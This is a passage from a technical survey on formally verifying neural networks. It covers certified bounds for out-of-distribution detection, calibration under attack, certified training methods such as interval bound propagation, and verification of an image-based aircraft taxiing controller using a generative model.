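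Berrada and colleagues computed the guaranteed AUC by replacing the confidence on each unfamiliar image with a proven upper limit over a norm ball. They computed the adversarial AUC using the highest confidence an attack could find. The true worst-case AUC lies between these two values.

They tested networks that had not been trained with verification in mind. The digit classifiers had to recognise images from EMNIST, a related dataset that includes letters, as unfamiliar, and the networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to do the same for images from CIFAR-100. The table shows some of the results.

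| Network | Radius | Guaranteed AUC, bound propagation | Guaranteed AUC, functional Lagrangian | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, digits | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Bayesian, digits | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| Dropout, digits | 0.01 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| Dropout, digits | 0.05 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
| Largest dropout, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

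A guaranteed AUC of zero means that the proven upper limit on the model's confidence for every unfamiliar image was above its confidence for every familiar one. The functional Lagrangian raises the guarantee to 29.5%, which means that at least 29.5% of pairs stay in the right order under any attack within the radius. This is a considerable improvement, but it does not prove that the detector is better than a coin toss. Reversing the detector's decisions would give an AUC of 70.5% only if the true AUC were 29.5%, and the true value may be anywhere above that lower limit.

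The uninformative classifier from the semantic distance test gives every image the same confidence, so every pair is a tie and its AUC is exactly 50% at any radius. This is higher than every other guarantee except the Bayesian network's at the smaller radii, which were 65.0% at 0.01 and 53.1% at 0.03.

For the Bayesian network, the AUC under attack rises slightly as the radius grows, when it should fall or stay the same. The attack must therefore have missed some harmful changes at the larger radii, and part of the gap may come from this weakness. On the digit dropout network at radius 0.05, however, the attack lowered the AUC to 44.0%, so no verifier could have proved that this detector beats chance.

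The largest CIFAR-10 network has about half a million weights but only one random layer, which switches off a fifth of its 128 values. The paper lists 11.8 million neurons, but the architecture in its appendix implies about 92,000. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius of 0.001 is only about a quarter of the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record.

Attacks can still distort a model's uncertainty estimates. In one experiment from *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), changes to the input nearly eliminated the difference in entropy that a Bayesian digit classifier needed to recognise unfamiliar images. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, report that leading detectors of unfamiliar inputs are still highly vulnerable to attack. Their own detector adds random noise to an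 image many times, then combines the median of the resulting scores with a measure of how much they vary, because scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more. It raised AUC by up to 40 points over earlier methods, but its robustness was tested with attacks and has not been proved.

### Allowing a whole family of noise distributions

Berrada and colleagues also tested an ordinary digit network on images with random noise. The noise $\omega$ in each pixel is independent of the others and never exceeds 0.04 in size. Its exact distribution is unknown, so the limit on average confidence must hold for every distribution that also satisfies

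$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\omega}\big] \le e^{\sigma^2 t^2/2} \quad \text{for all } t,$$

with $\sigma = 0.1$. This condition forces the noise to have mean zero and makes large total deviations unlikely. Suppose a neuron adds up the noise in all 784 pixels. The worst case is 31.4, but it requires every pixel to reach its limit in the same direction. Under the condition above, the sum exceeds 10 with a probability of at most 0.17%.

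A linear multiplier cannot exploit the rarity of extreme activations because its average depends only on the mean of the noise. Berrada and colleagues therefore added an exponential term to the multiplier for the first layer. The term subtracts a large amount from extreme values in the maximisation over that layer's activations, but adds little to the average over the noise because such values are rare. It raised the guaranteed AUC to 23.2%, from 5.4% with bound propagation and 5.6% with linear multipliers, but this is still well below 50%.

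A smaller $\sigma$ would probably have given a tighter bound without excluding any noise distribution. By Hoeffding's lemma, all zero-mean noise between $-0.04$ and $0.04$ satisfies the condition with $\sigma = 0.04$. With that value, the 0.17% limit in the example would already apply to sums above 4.

### Bounded weights and intermediate bounds

Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires random quantities to have bounded ranges and that its results depend heavily on the bounds for intermediate layers.

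A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so each weight of the Bayesian networks was truncated to within three standard deviations of its mean. A single weight drawn from the original distribution has a 0.27% chance of falling outside that range. But a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 neurons and ten outputs has about 118,000 weights, so roughly 320 of them would fall outside on a typical draw. The proof therefore applies to a modified network. Limits of 5.5 standard deviations would contain all the weights in over 99% of draws, but the wider ranges would loosen every bound.

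Tests of ordinary robustness on Bayesian digit classifiers show that intermediate bounds matter. For a network with two layers of 256 neurons each, the functional Lagrangian proved 87.4% of the test images robust at a radius of 0.001, compared with 79.6% for linear bound propagation alone. An attack left 89.2% correct, so the proven figure was close to the true one. With simpler interval bounds for the intermediate layers, the functional Lagrangian proved only 63.4% robust. For a network with two layers of 512 neurons each, it proved 42.4% robust even with the better bounds, while 74.8% withstood the attack.

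The code is part of *jax_verify*, a library that also includes interval bounds, the triangle relaxation and several other verification methods. DeepMind no longer maintains the library. Its GitHub page shows that DeepMind archived it on 21 October 2024, which made it read-only. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the last code change as August 2023. The licence still allows others to copy and develop the code. Researchers still refer to the method, and *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) describes it as a general framework for probabilistic specifications.

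### Newer guarantees for Bayesian networks

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* sets out two definitions of robustness used in work on Bayesian networks. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a randomly drawn network behaves safely over the whole input set. Decision robustness concerns the averaged prediction, as in the functional Lagrangian experiments. A model can have poor probabilistic robustness but good decision robustness. For example, if every drawn network fails at a different point, none is safe over the whole set, but their average may be safe at every point. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) reports bounds on probabilistic robustness up to 40% tighter than earlier ones.

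Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, use sampling instead of relaxation. A software engineering conference accepted the paper in October 2025. They draw random inputs and weights, run the network, and enclose the outputs in a convex shape with $L$ flat sides. For $n$ outputs, the shape misses at most a share $\epsilon$ of the output distribution, with a confidence of at least $1-\beta$, if the number of samples is at least

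$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + n + L\right).$$

With ten outputs, 20 sides, $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $\beta = 0.1\%$, about 5,840 samples are enough. However, the guarantee covers inputs drawn at random, and an attacker can choose one from the 1% left uncovered.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst quarter. This is useful when rare failures matter more than average behaviour, but the proven error shrinks slowly as the number of samples $N$ grows. One part of it is proportional to $N^{-1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of outputs, so with ten outputs, halving that part takes 1,024 times as many samples.

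*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives a method for ordinary networks with random inputs. The method computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output has a given property, then repeatedly refines them. It works with one given input distribution, while the noise test above covers a whole family of distributions.

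### Low confidence near decision boundaries

A model should also have low confidence where a tiny change to the input would change its label. One can require, over the whole input space, that any two inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other receive the same label if both predictions have a confidence above $\tau$. A verifier can check this with two linked copies of the network, as with monotonicity.

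*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) replaces softmax with a piecewise linear approximation with a known error, then passes the two copies of the network to an existing solver. The approximation error grows with the number of labels, so the method works only for networks with two to five outputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) proves cases where an earlier tool ran out of time or reported false counterexamples because its approximation of softmax was too coarse.

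On the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark with $\epsilon = 0.001$, the newer method needed 2,838 splits at $\tau = 0.99$ and 168,798 at $\tau = 0.6$. A higher threshold is easier to verify because a violation requires the network's output to change much more sharply between the two inputs. If the prediction moves from one label to another with confidence above $\tau$ for both inputs, the difference between the two labels' logits must change by at least $2\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$, which is 9.2 for $\tau = 0.99$ and 0.8 for $\tau = 0.6$.

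A network that never reaches the confidence threshold satisfies the specification vacuously. *Differential Zonotopes* warns of this problem. A proof at $\tau = 0.99$ is therefore informative only when reported with the share of real inputs on which the network is at least that confident.

### Calibration under attack

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Berrada and colleagues formulated, but did not test, a related specification that requires the expected entropy of a prediction to rise with the variance of the input noise. As written, the condition applies in both directions, so it is almost impossible to satisfy: two noise distributions with the same variance but different shapes would have to produce exactly the same expected entropy.

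*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) defines the certified calibration error as the largest calibration error an attacker can cause by changing each image in a dataset by up to a given radius. The paper estimates this maximum numerically and calls the resulting certificate approximate. The estimate is not a sound bound because it may miss a worse attack.

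Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, group a medical image classifier's predictions into bins by confidence and add three terms for each bin: the calibration error on unaltered images, a statistical allowance for the limited number of images, and the radius of allowed image changes multiplied by the steepest slope of the confidence at any image in the bin. They call the result a certificate, but the slope at an image does not limit the slope nearby. Suppose a classifier has two labels, and the gap between its logits is 10 and falls by 100 per unit of distance. The confidence is almost 100% and barely changes with the gap at that point, so the third term predicts a drop of 0.0005 within a radius of 0.1, while the actual drop is 0.5. The statistical allowance also does not limit how many predictions become wrong under attack.

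The experiments confirm that the formula can fail. On data similar to the calibration images, the measured error stayed within the limit for 90% to 99% of bins with the main type of network. On data from a different distribution, the share was sometimes only 20%. A sound verifier could use the same decomposition if it replaced the slopes with proven bounds on confidence and bounded the number of changed labels.

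*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) derives a condition that would guarantee a useful confidence score for models that answer questions about images. If no attack can move any score by more than $\gamma$, a correct answer that originally scores more than $2\gamma$ above an incorrect one will still score higher under attack. The share of correct-incorrect pairs with such a gap is therefore a lower limit on the AUC under attack. None of the paper's confidence measures met this condition with a small enough $\gamma$. A score that fails the condition could still be useful on average, because the limit on $\gamma$ must hold for every input, including the most vulnerable.

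## Training a network together with its verifier

The Bayesian and dropout networks with the weak guarantees above were trained without regard to verification. When a proof fails on a trained network, the verifier also doesn't show how to change the weights so that the proof would succeed. Certified training addresses both problems by including a proven bound in the training loss.

That bound must be fast to compute. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so 90 passes through them require 5.4 million evaluations of the bound. The original dual method was far too slow for this because it searched for good multipliers separately for each input. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) replaced the search with a second neural network and trained both networks at once, which they call predictor-verifier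 training.

### The predictor and the verifier

The predictor $P$ is an ordinary classifier with weights $w$. The verifier $V$ is another network, with weights $\theta$. For each training image, the verifier takes the values of the predictor's neurons and the correct label $y$, and returns a complete set of dual variables. Putting these into the dual formula gives an upper bound $\zeta$ on the worst violation of the specification in the input set. Training minimises the average over the training images of

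$$(1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(P(x), y\big) + \kappa \ln\!\big(1 + e^{\zeta}\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the proven bound. The paper prints $\ln(1+\zeta)$ for the second part, which is undefined when $\zeta$ is $-1$ or less, although a proof needs $\zeta$ to be zero or negative. The formula above is probably what the paper intended.

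Each training step works as follows:

1. The predictor processes a small batch of images, and bound propagation computes limits for all its neurons.
2. The verifier returns multipliers for each image, which determine $\zeta$.
3. A gradient step changes $\theta$ to tighten the bound.
4. A gradient step changes $w$ to fit the labels better and make the predictor easier to verify.

Both networks minimise the same loss, so their objectives do not conflict. The radius of the norm ball grows from zero to its final value over the first half of training, a schedule that Dvijotham and colleagues found necessary.

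By weak duality, every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so a badly trained verifier can loosen the bound but cannot make it false. For the small network that computes $|x|$, whose maximum is 1, a verifier that returned 5 for both multipliers would give a bound of 10, which is valid but too loose to be useful. The bounds are also valid for images the verifier has never seen, so a verifier that generalises poorly proves the property for fewer images without producing any incorrect proofs. An earlier method by Kolter and Wong could not have used a network in this way, because its dual variables must satisfy constraints that a network's approximate output would violate.

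The verifier learns only the certificate. People still write the specification by hand, and its relation and input set enter $\zeta$ unchanged. Learning the specification would be riskier, because an error in it would change which property is proved. The method accepts any specification that is linear in the outputs, but the experiments tested only robustness in norm balls.

That choice of specification makes the training problem easier. On MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, the best value of $\kappa$ was 1, which removes the ordinary classification loss. The predictor still learns to classify because the robustness specification contains the correct label of each training image. A monotonicity specification contains no labels, so with $\kappa = 1$ a constant predictor would be a perfect solution.

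### How much the learned verifier added

The networks had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The table gives error rates on images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column is a proven upper limit on the error under any attack within the radius. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share of images that are provably classified correctly under every such attack.

| Dataset and radius | Training method | Error, no attack | Error under attack | Proven limit |
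|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Predictor-verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Kolter and Wong | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Predictor-verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Kolter and Wong | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Predictor-verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | On attacked images | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |

Dvijotham and colleagues believed theirs was the first useful proven limit for CIFAR-10, but their network misclassified more than half of the unaltered images. The same kind of network had an error rate of 26.27% after ordinary training.

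Predictor-verifier training took 6 minutes on MNIST to reach the performance that Kolter and Wong's method reached in 5 hours. Dvijotham and colleagues used a faster graphics card, and after allowing for that, they estimated that their method was about 25 times faster.

They compared three designs for the verifier:

- **Constant.** It always returns zeros and has nothing to learn. The resulting bound is the same as from interval arithmetic.
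- **Direct.** A separate small network for each layer sees only that layer's input and the correct label, and returns that layer's multipliers.
- **Backward-forward.** Each term of the dual bound involves the multipliers of at most two neighbouring layers, so in theory dynamic programming could find the best ones. This design imitates that calculation. One chain of small networks passes information from the output back to the input, and a second chain then produces the multipliers from the first layer to the last.

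All networks in this comparison used $\kappa = 1$, and the proven limits come directly from the verifier's multipliers. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Verifier | Error under attack | Proven limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Constant | 3.08% | 5.00% | 1.92 |
| MNIST | Direct | 2.87% | 4.44% | 1.57 |
| MNIST | Backward-forward | 3.07% | 4.72% | 1.65 |
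| SVHN | Constant | 38.03% | 45.92% | 7.89 |
| SVHN | Direct | 35.98% | 42.93% | 6.95 |
| SVHN | Backward-forward | 33.14% | 41.52% | 8.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 69.32% | 72.21% | 2.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Direct | 67.68% | 70.79% | 3.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Backward-forward | 68.05% | 71.36% | 3.31 |

The learned verifier gained very little on MNIST. The best design lowered the proven limit from 5.00% to 4.44%, a difference of 56 of the 10,000 test images, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs. The constant verifier already did better than Kolter and Wong's 5.82%. The gain on SVHN was larger, at 4.4 points.

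The last column suggests that even this larger gain did not come from tighter proofs. On SVHN the backward-forward design had the lowest proven limit but also the widest gap, and on CIFAR-10 the constant verifier had the narrowest gap. In both cases the predictor improved, making fewer errors under attack. Perhaps a better verifier during training lets the predictor stay more accurate for the same amount of looseness. A cleaner test would compare the bounds from all three verifiers on one finished predictor.

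The SVHN results allow one such comparison. The backward-forward network matches the network in the first table in error rate, both with and without attack, so they are apparently the same network. The limit proved with its verifier's learned multipliers is 41.52%, and the more thorough verification behind the headline figure lowers this to 37.56%. The learned multipliers therefore gave a limit about 4 percentage points higher than the dual method could prove.

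### Interval bounds without a learned verifier

Later in 2018, much of the same team dropped the verifier network and trained with plain interval bounds, which amounts to using the constant verifier (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*). The method sets the correct label's logit to its lower bound and every other logit to its upper bound, then applies the usual classification loss to these worst-case values. It adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, with a weight that falls during training from 1 to about $1/2$.

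One refinement merges the last layer with the specification. Suppose the last hidden value $a$ lies between 1 and 2, the correct logit is $3a$ and a rival's is $2a$. Bounding each logit separately allows the rival to reach 4 while the correct logit is only 3, so the proof fails. Subtracting the correct logit's formula from the rival's before bounding gives $2a - 3a = -a$, which is at most $-1$, so the correct logit is always larger and the proof succeeds.

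| Dataset | Predictor-verifier | Interval training, exact solver | Interval training, intervals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.44% | 2.23% | 2.92% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 37.56% | 37.60% | 39.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 or 8/255 | 73.33% | 67.96% | 68.44% |

These are again proven limits on the error. The comparison is not controlled, because Gowal and colleagues used much larger networks than the earlier paper, with up to 17 million parameters, and an exact solver with up to ten minutes per image. But the last column shows that the solver accounts for only a small part of the improvement on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On SVHN, their results at best match the earlier ones.

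Interval bounds need little computation, which made the larger networks possible. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval training, 8.5 seconds with training on attacked images and 2 minutes with a later version of Kolter and Wong's method. The time saved also allowed more tuning.

Interval bounds are usually very loose, but training with them changes the network so that they become much tighter. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, replacing intervals with the exact solver lowers the proven upper bound on the error rate by only half a percentage point. At 2/255, the solver lowers it by about 6 points, from 55.88% to 49.98%. The later version of Kolter and Wong's method still did better at this smaller radius.

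Gowal and colleagues also trained an 8-million-parameter network on a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, at a radius of 1/255. The proven upper bound on the error was 93.87%, so the network provably classified about 6% of the images correctly. Its error without an attack was 84.04%, compared with 48.84% for ordinary training.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

A tighter relaxation proves more about a finished network, but training with one can give worse results. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with different relaxations at a radius of 0.3. Interval training certified 86.8% of the images, while CROWN, the tightest relaxation in the comparison, certified only 70.2%.

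Jovanović and colleagues also proved that, with a perfect optimiser, training with a strictly tighter relaxation could not produce a worse network than interval training. The tighter relaxation would certify every image that intervals certify on the best interval-trained network, so the best network for the tighter relaxation must be at least as good. The worse results in practice therefore come from how gradient descent finds the weights, and they identify two causes.

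Some tight bounds are **discontinuous**, meaning that they jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN bounds a ReLU from below by one of two lines, $a \ge 0$ or $a \ge z$, chosen by comparing the limits on the input $z$. If $z$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, CROWN uses the first line, and the lower bound on the output is 0. If the upper limit on $z$ rises to 1.01, it uses the second, and the lower bound drops to $-1$. The gradient before the switch does not reflect this drop. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0 in both cases.

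Other bounds are highly **sensitive**. Their slopes depend on the weights and multiply from layer to layer, so the loss curves sharply and a gradient step can easily overshoot. This probably explains why DeepZ, another tight relaxation, certified only 69.8% even though the paper does not identify it as discontinuous. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the relaxations, but improving one property often made another worse.

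*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports that training with linear relaxations could take hundreds of times as long as ordinary training. Its method, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the inner layers and a tighter bound only for the output. As training proceeds, it gradually switches to intervals for every layer.

### Certified training in 2026

The best recent methods for ordinary ReLU networks still use interval bounds, but combine them with attacks. A simple version, called MTL-IBP, minimises

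$$\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}},$$

where the first loss uses the worst-case logits and the second uses the most harmful image that a search finds. The first is at least as large as the true worst-case loss and the second is at most as large, so the mixture may be on either side. A training loss does not have to be sound, however, because branch and bound checks the finished network separately. Another method, SABR, applies interval bounds to a small box around the attacked image instead of the whole norm ball.

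Networks trained only on attacked images are more accurate, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained one for CIFAR-10 that classified 88% of unaltered images correctly and 73% under attack at 2/255. The verifier certified 1.2% of the 500 images tested. De Palma used such networks as teachers, training a second network to reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer while also minimising a mixed loss. At 2/255, this raised accuracy on unaltered images by 1.8 points and certified accuracy by 0.9 points.

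In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) instead use the teacher's probabilities, training the student so that its prediction on an attacked image matches the teacher's prediction on the unaltered one. Ordinary training on attacked images always rewards a larger gap between the correct logit and the rest, but matching a teacher's probabilities gives that gap a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct label 90% and another label 5%, the target gap between their logits is $\ln 18 \approx 2.9$.

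The table shows certified accuracy, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training, retuned | 55.99% (67.49%) | 35.28% (48.51%) | 19.82% (26.77%) |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% (78.82%) | 35.41% (54.28%) | 27.73% (35.97%) |
| De Palma | 64.60% (81.55%) | 35.52% (55.13%) | 27.88% (43.78%) |
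| Melis and colleagues | 65.08% (79.21%) | 35.84% (53.69%) | 28.19% (40.06%) |
| SortNet | 56.94% (67.72%) | 40.39% (54.84%) | 18.18% (25.69%) |

The architecture of SortNet, a non-ReLU network from 2022, limits how fast the outputs can change. This approach works best at the largest radius. On the reduced ImageNet, De Palma's method certified 14.12% of the images, more than twice the 2018 figure, and correctly classified 28.62% of the unaltered images.

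The differences between the newest methods are small compared with the effect of the experimental setup. When Melis and colleagues reran De Palma's method with their own teacher and settings, it certified 59.80% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 instead of 64.60%.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) ran 300 trials with different settings for each method and benchmark, rather than comparing single results. They kept the networks for which no other was better in both certified and ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods they studied, including the original interval training, produced some of these networks. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. At smaller radii the newer methods are clearly better, with SABR usually stronger on ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP on certified accuracy.

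Kaulen and colleagues also found that, in much of the published work, researchers had chosen settings on the same test images they used to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images, every method did worse on CIFAR-10. The interval training and MTL-IBP rows above come from a benchmark that used settings chosen on the test images, so those figures are probably somewhat too high.

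Verification also takes a lot of computing. Verifying the selected SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut the time to 227 hours and led to the same ranking.

### Nonlinear properties and penalties without a proof

All of these results concern ordinary robustness. Qin and colleagues verified nonlinear specifications but did not train their networks on proven bounds for those specifications. They trained their image classifiers with Kolter and Wong's method for ordinary robustness, and the better pendulum model with an energy penalty. In 2019 Kohli and colleagues still described training for consistency with physical laws as a goal. The text deletion experiments came closer by training on a proven bound for the classifier's probabilities.

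An energy penalty raises the loss whenever the network predicts a gain in energy at a training state. It needs no verifier and adds hardly any training time. It probably contributed to the higher verification bound of the pendulum model trained with it. But the penalty acts only at the training states, so the network may still predict gains in energy between them. Training can also leave a few large violations if they allow better predictions elsewhere. After training, only a verifier can establish where the property holds. The certified monotonic networks combined a penalty with an exact check of this kind.

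Replacing the penalty with an interval bound, as in robustness training, would work badly for energy. The half-metre pendulum from the experiments, swinging at 5 radians per second, has a kinetic energy of about 3.1 joules per kilogram. A norm ball of radius 0.02 in the network's scaled inputs lets the angular velocity vary by 0.2 radians per second and the height by 1 centimetre in either direction. Across this norm ball, the kinetic energy varies by 0.50 joules per kilogram and the potential energy by 0.20, for a total of 0.70. With separate intervals for the input and the output, the proof compares the highest predicted energy with the lowest current energy, which may belong to different states. Even for a perfect model, it would succeed only if the pendulum lost at least about 0.70 joules per kilogram, or 22% of its kinetic energy, in a tenth of a second.

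In robustness training, the network can adapt until the intervals are tight. Here, it could make them tight only by predicting too much friction. A useful bound has to account for how the prediction depends on the current state. Linear relaxations do this, but they are harder to train with.

Certified training with such bounds has made more progress in control. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that a network can be trained on any specification of the form $g(x) > 0$ if the verifier can compute a lower bound on $g(x)$, because that bound is differentiable in the network's weights. In a quadrotor example, a model trained this way was 5 times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) applies certified training to controllers that must be provably stable.

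### Learned certificates and learned search

The leading image methods of 2026 do not use learned dual variables, but researchers now use neural networks as certificates in another way. In *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), a network $V$ assigns a number to every state of a system with random disturbances. If $V$ satisfies certain inequalities at every state, this guarantees a lower bound on the probability that the system behaves as required.

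Such a certificate $V$ proves nothing if it breaks an inequality anywhere, whereas any choice of dual variables gives a valid bound, though it may be loose. The method therefore divides the state space into regions and uses interval arithmetic to bound $V$ and its expected rate of change over each whole region. The training loss penalises regions where these bounds do not establish the inequalities. Smaller regions give tighter bounds, and the paper proves that, under its assumptions, the loss for a suitable certificate approaches zero as the regions shrink.

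Learning can also guide the search for a proof. In 2019, Kohli and colleagues hoped that AI would help verification keep up with larger AI systems. In branch and bound, the verifier splits a neuron's behavior into two cases, and the choice of neuron strongly affects the running time. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* uses a neural network to make this choice. A bad choice makes the search longer but cannot lead to a false proof, because the verifier still has to prove both cases.

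## Specifications that contain a learned model

Putting a learned model in the specification is riskier than using one to search for a proof, but some requirements are hard to specify any other way. Nobody can write a formula that defines which grids of pixels are realistic pictures of a runway, or how a street scene changes when it snows.

A specification can include a second network trained on examples. This network can define the input set by generating the images over which the property must hold. It can also define part of the property, for instance by detecting whether an image contains a stop sign. The verifier then treats both networks as one larger network. The proof is as rigorous as any other, but it covers only what the second network generates or recognises.

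### Runway images from a generator

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera on its wing. The controller is a network that reads the image and estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centre line and its heading error $\theta$. A fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle:

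$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta.$$

The aircraft must stay on the runway and move towards its centre. Both requirements concern the aircraft's position, but the controller's input is an image of 128 pixels. Even splitting each pixel's range in two would give $2^{128}$ cases, and nearly all of them would be noise.

Katz and colleagues therefore trained a generator $G$ that takes $p$, $\theta$ and two latent variables $z$ and returns an image. The latent variables account for whatever else changes the image, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Feeding the generator's output into the controller $f$ gives a network $f(G(p,\theta,z))$ with only four inputs, all with known ranges.

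The training data were 10,000 images from a flight simulator, taken along 200 metres of one runway, up to 11 metres from the centre line and with heading errors of up to 30 degrees. The generator learned by competing with a second network, the discriminator, which was trained to distinguish the generator's images from the simulator's. This first generator had a convolutional design that most verifiers could not handle, so a simpler network with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons was trained to copy its output. Another network of the same size, trained directly against the discriminator, produced only views from between the centre-line dashes. A proof based on that network could have verified a controller that failed whenever a dash was in view.

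The proof has three steps:

1. Divide the positions and headings into $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$ cells.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angle over all its states and all values of $z$. The angle is a weighted sum of the network's outputs, so this is an ordinary linear specification. The verifier used DeepZ with branch and bound.
3. Use the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft might reach next.

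For a speed $v$ and a time step $\Delta t$, the next position lies between

$$p_{\min} + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta_{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\max} + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta_{\max},$$

and a similar formula bounds the next heading. Over the range of the training images, a cell is about 17 centimetres wide and covers half a degree. At 5 metres per second and a heading error of about 10 degrees, the aircraft moves 87 to 91 centimetres sideways in one second. The possible next positions then span 21 centimetres and touch two or three columns of cells. Counting all of those cells as reachable makes the result pessimistic but keeps it sound. The latent variables may also take new values at every step, so the proof covers any sequence of generated images.

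To check that the aircraft stays on the runway, Katz and colleagues marked all cells more than 10 metres from the centre line, then every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and repeated this until nothing changed. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway indefinitely. The unmarked cells include every position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. The analysis is inconclusive for the remaining cells, where the aircraft is near the edge and points outwards. For the second requirement, they started from all positions on the runway with heading errors of up to 10 degrees and followed the reachable cells forward. After 16 seconds, the reachable set had shrunk to a small region near the centre and no longer changed.

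### The gap between generated and real images

The proof applies to a real image only if the generator can produce that image, and the generator will almost never match one exactly. Katz and colleagues therefore used the verifier to find the Euclidean distance from each training image to the nearest image that the generator can produce for the same state. They measured the generator's coverage as the share of training images within a chosen distance. This measure correctly ranked the generator that missed the dashes below the one used in the proof.

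The measure is weaker evidence for the safety claim. It uses the generator's training images, so it does not test new ones. Small distances can also matter a great deal. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1, and so does changing all 128 pixels by about 0.09 (23/255). In earlier tests, sequences of small image disturbances made a network that controls taxiing steer the aircraft off the runway.

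One way to close this gap is to put a norm ball around every generated image and prove the property for

$$f\big(G(p,\theta,z) + e\big) \quad \text{with } \|e\| \le r.$$

The proof would then cover every real image within distance $r$ of a generated one for the same state. The noise would also add 128 inputs to the verification problem. Katz and colleagues leave the combination of generated images and noise to future work, along with other weather and times of day.

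They also changed the input set after seeing their first verification results. The generator often produced images with visible flaws when a latent variable was near the end of its range, so they cut the range from $[-1,1]$ to $[-0.8,0.8]$, which removes 36% of the latent values. They report little loss of coverage, and removing unrealistic images is reasonable, but a smaller input set also makes the property easier to prove.

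The network is small compared with what a real system would need. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), which studies the same aircraft, notes that the original colour images had $200 \times 360$ pixels, or 216,000 numbers. These were reduced to 128 to make verification possible.

### Learning how images change

A generator can also start from a given image and produce altered versions of it. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train one on pairs of images in which the second is a changed version of the first, such as the same room under different lighting. The learned perturbation set of an image $x$ is

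$$S(x) = \{\,g(z,x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon\,\}.$$

The input set is a norm ball in the space of latent variables rather than pixels, and the generator $g$ maps each point in the ball to an image.

Wong and Kolter require such a set to contain a close approximation of every real changed image, which matters for proofs. They also require real changes to be likely when $z$ is drawn at random, which matters for generating training data. They prove that a conditional variational autoencoder, a common type of generator, meets both requirements if its training loss is low enough, and they measure how well it meets them on test images.

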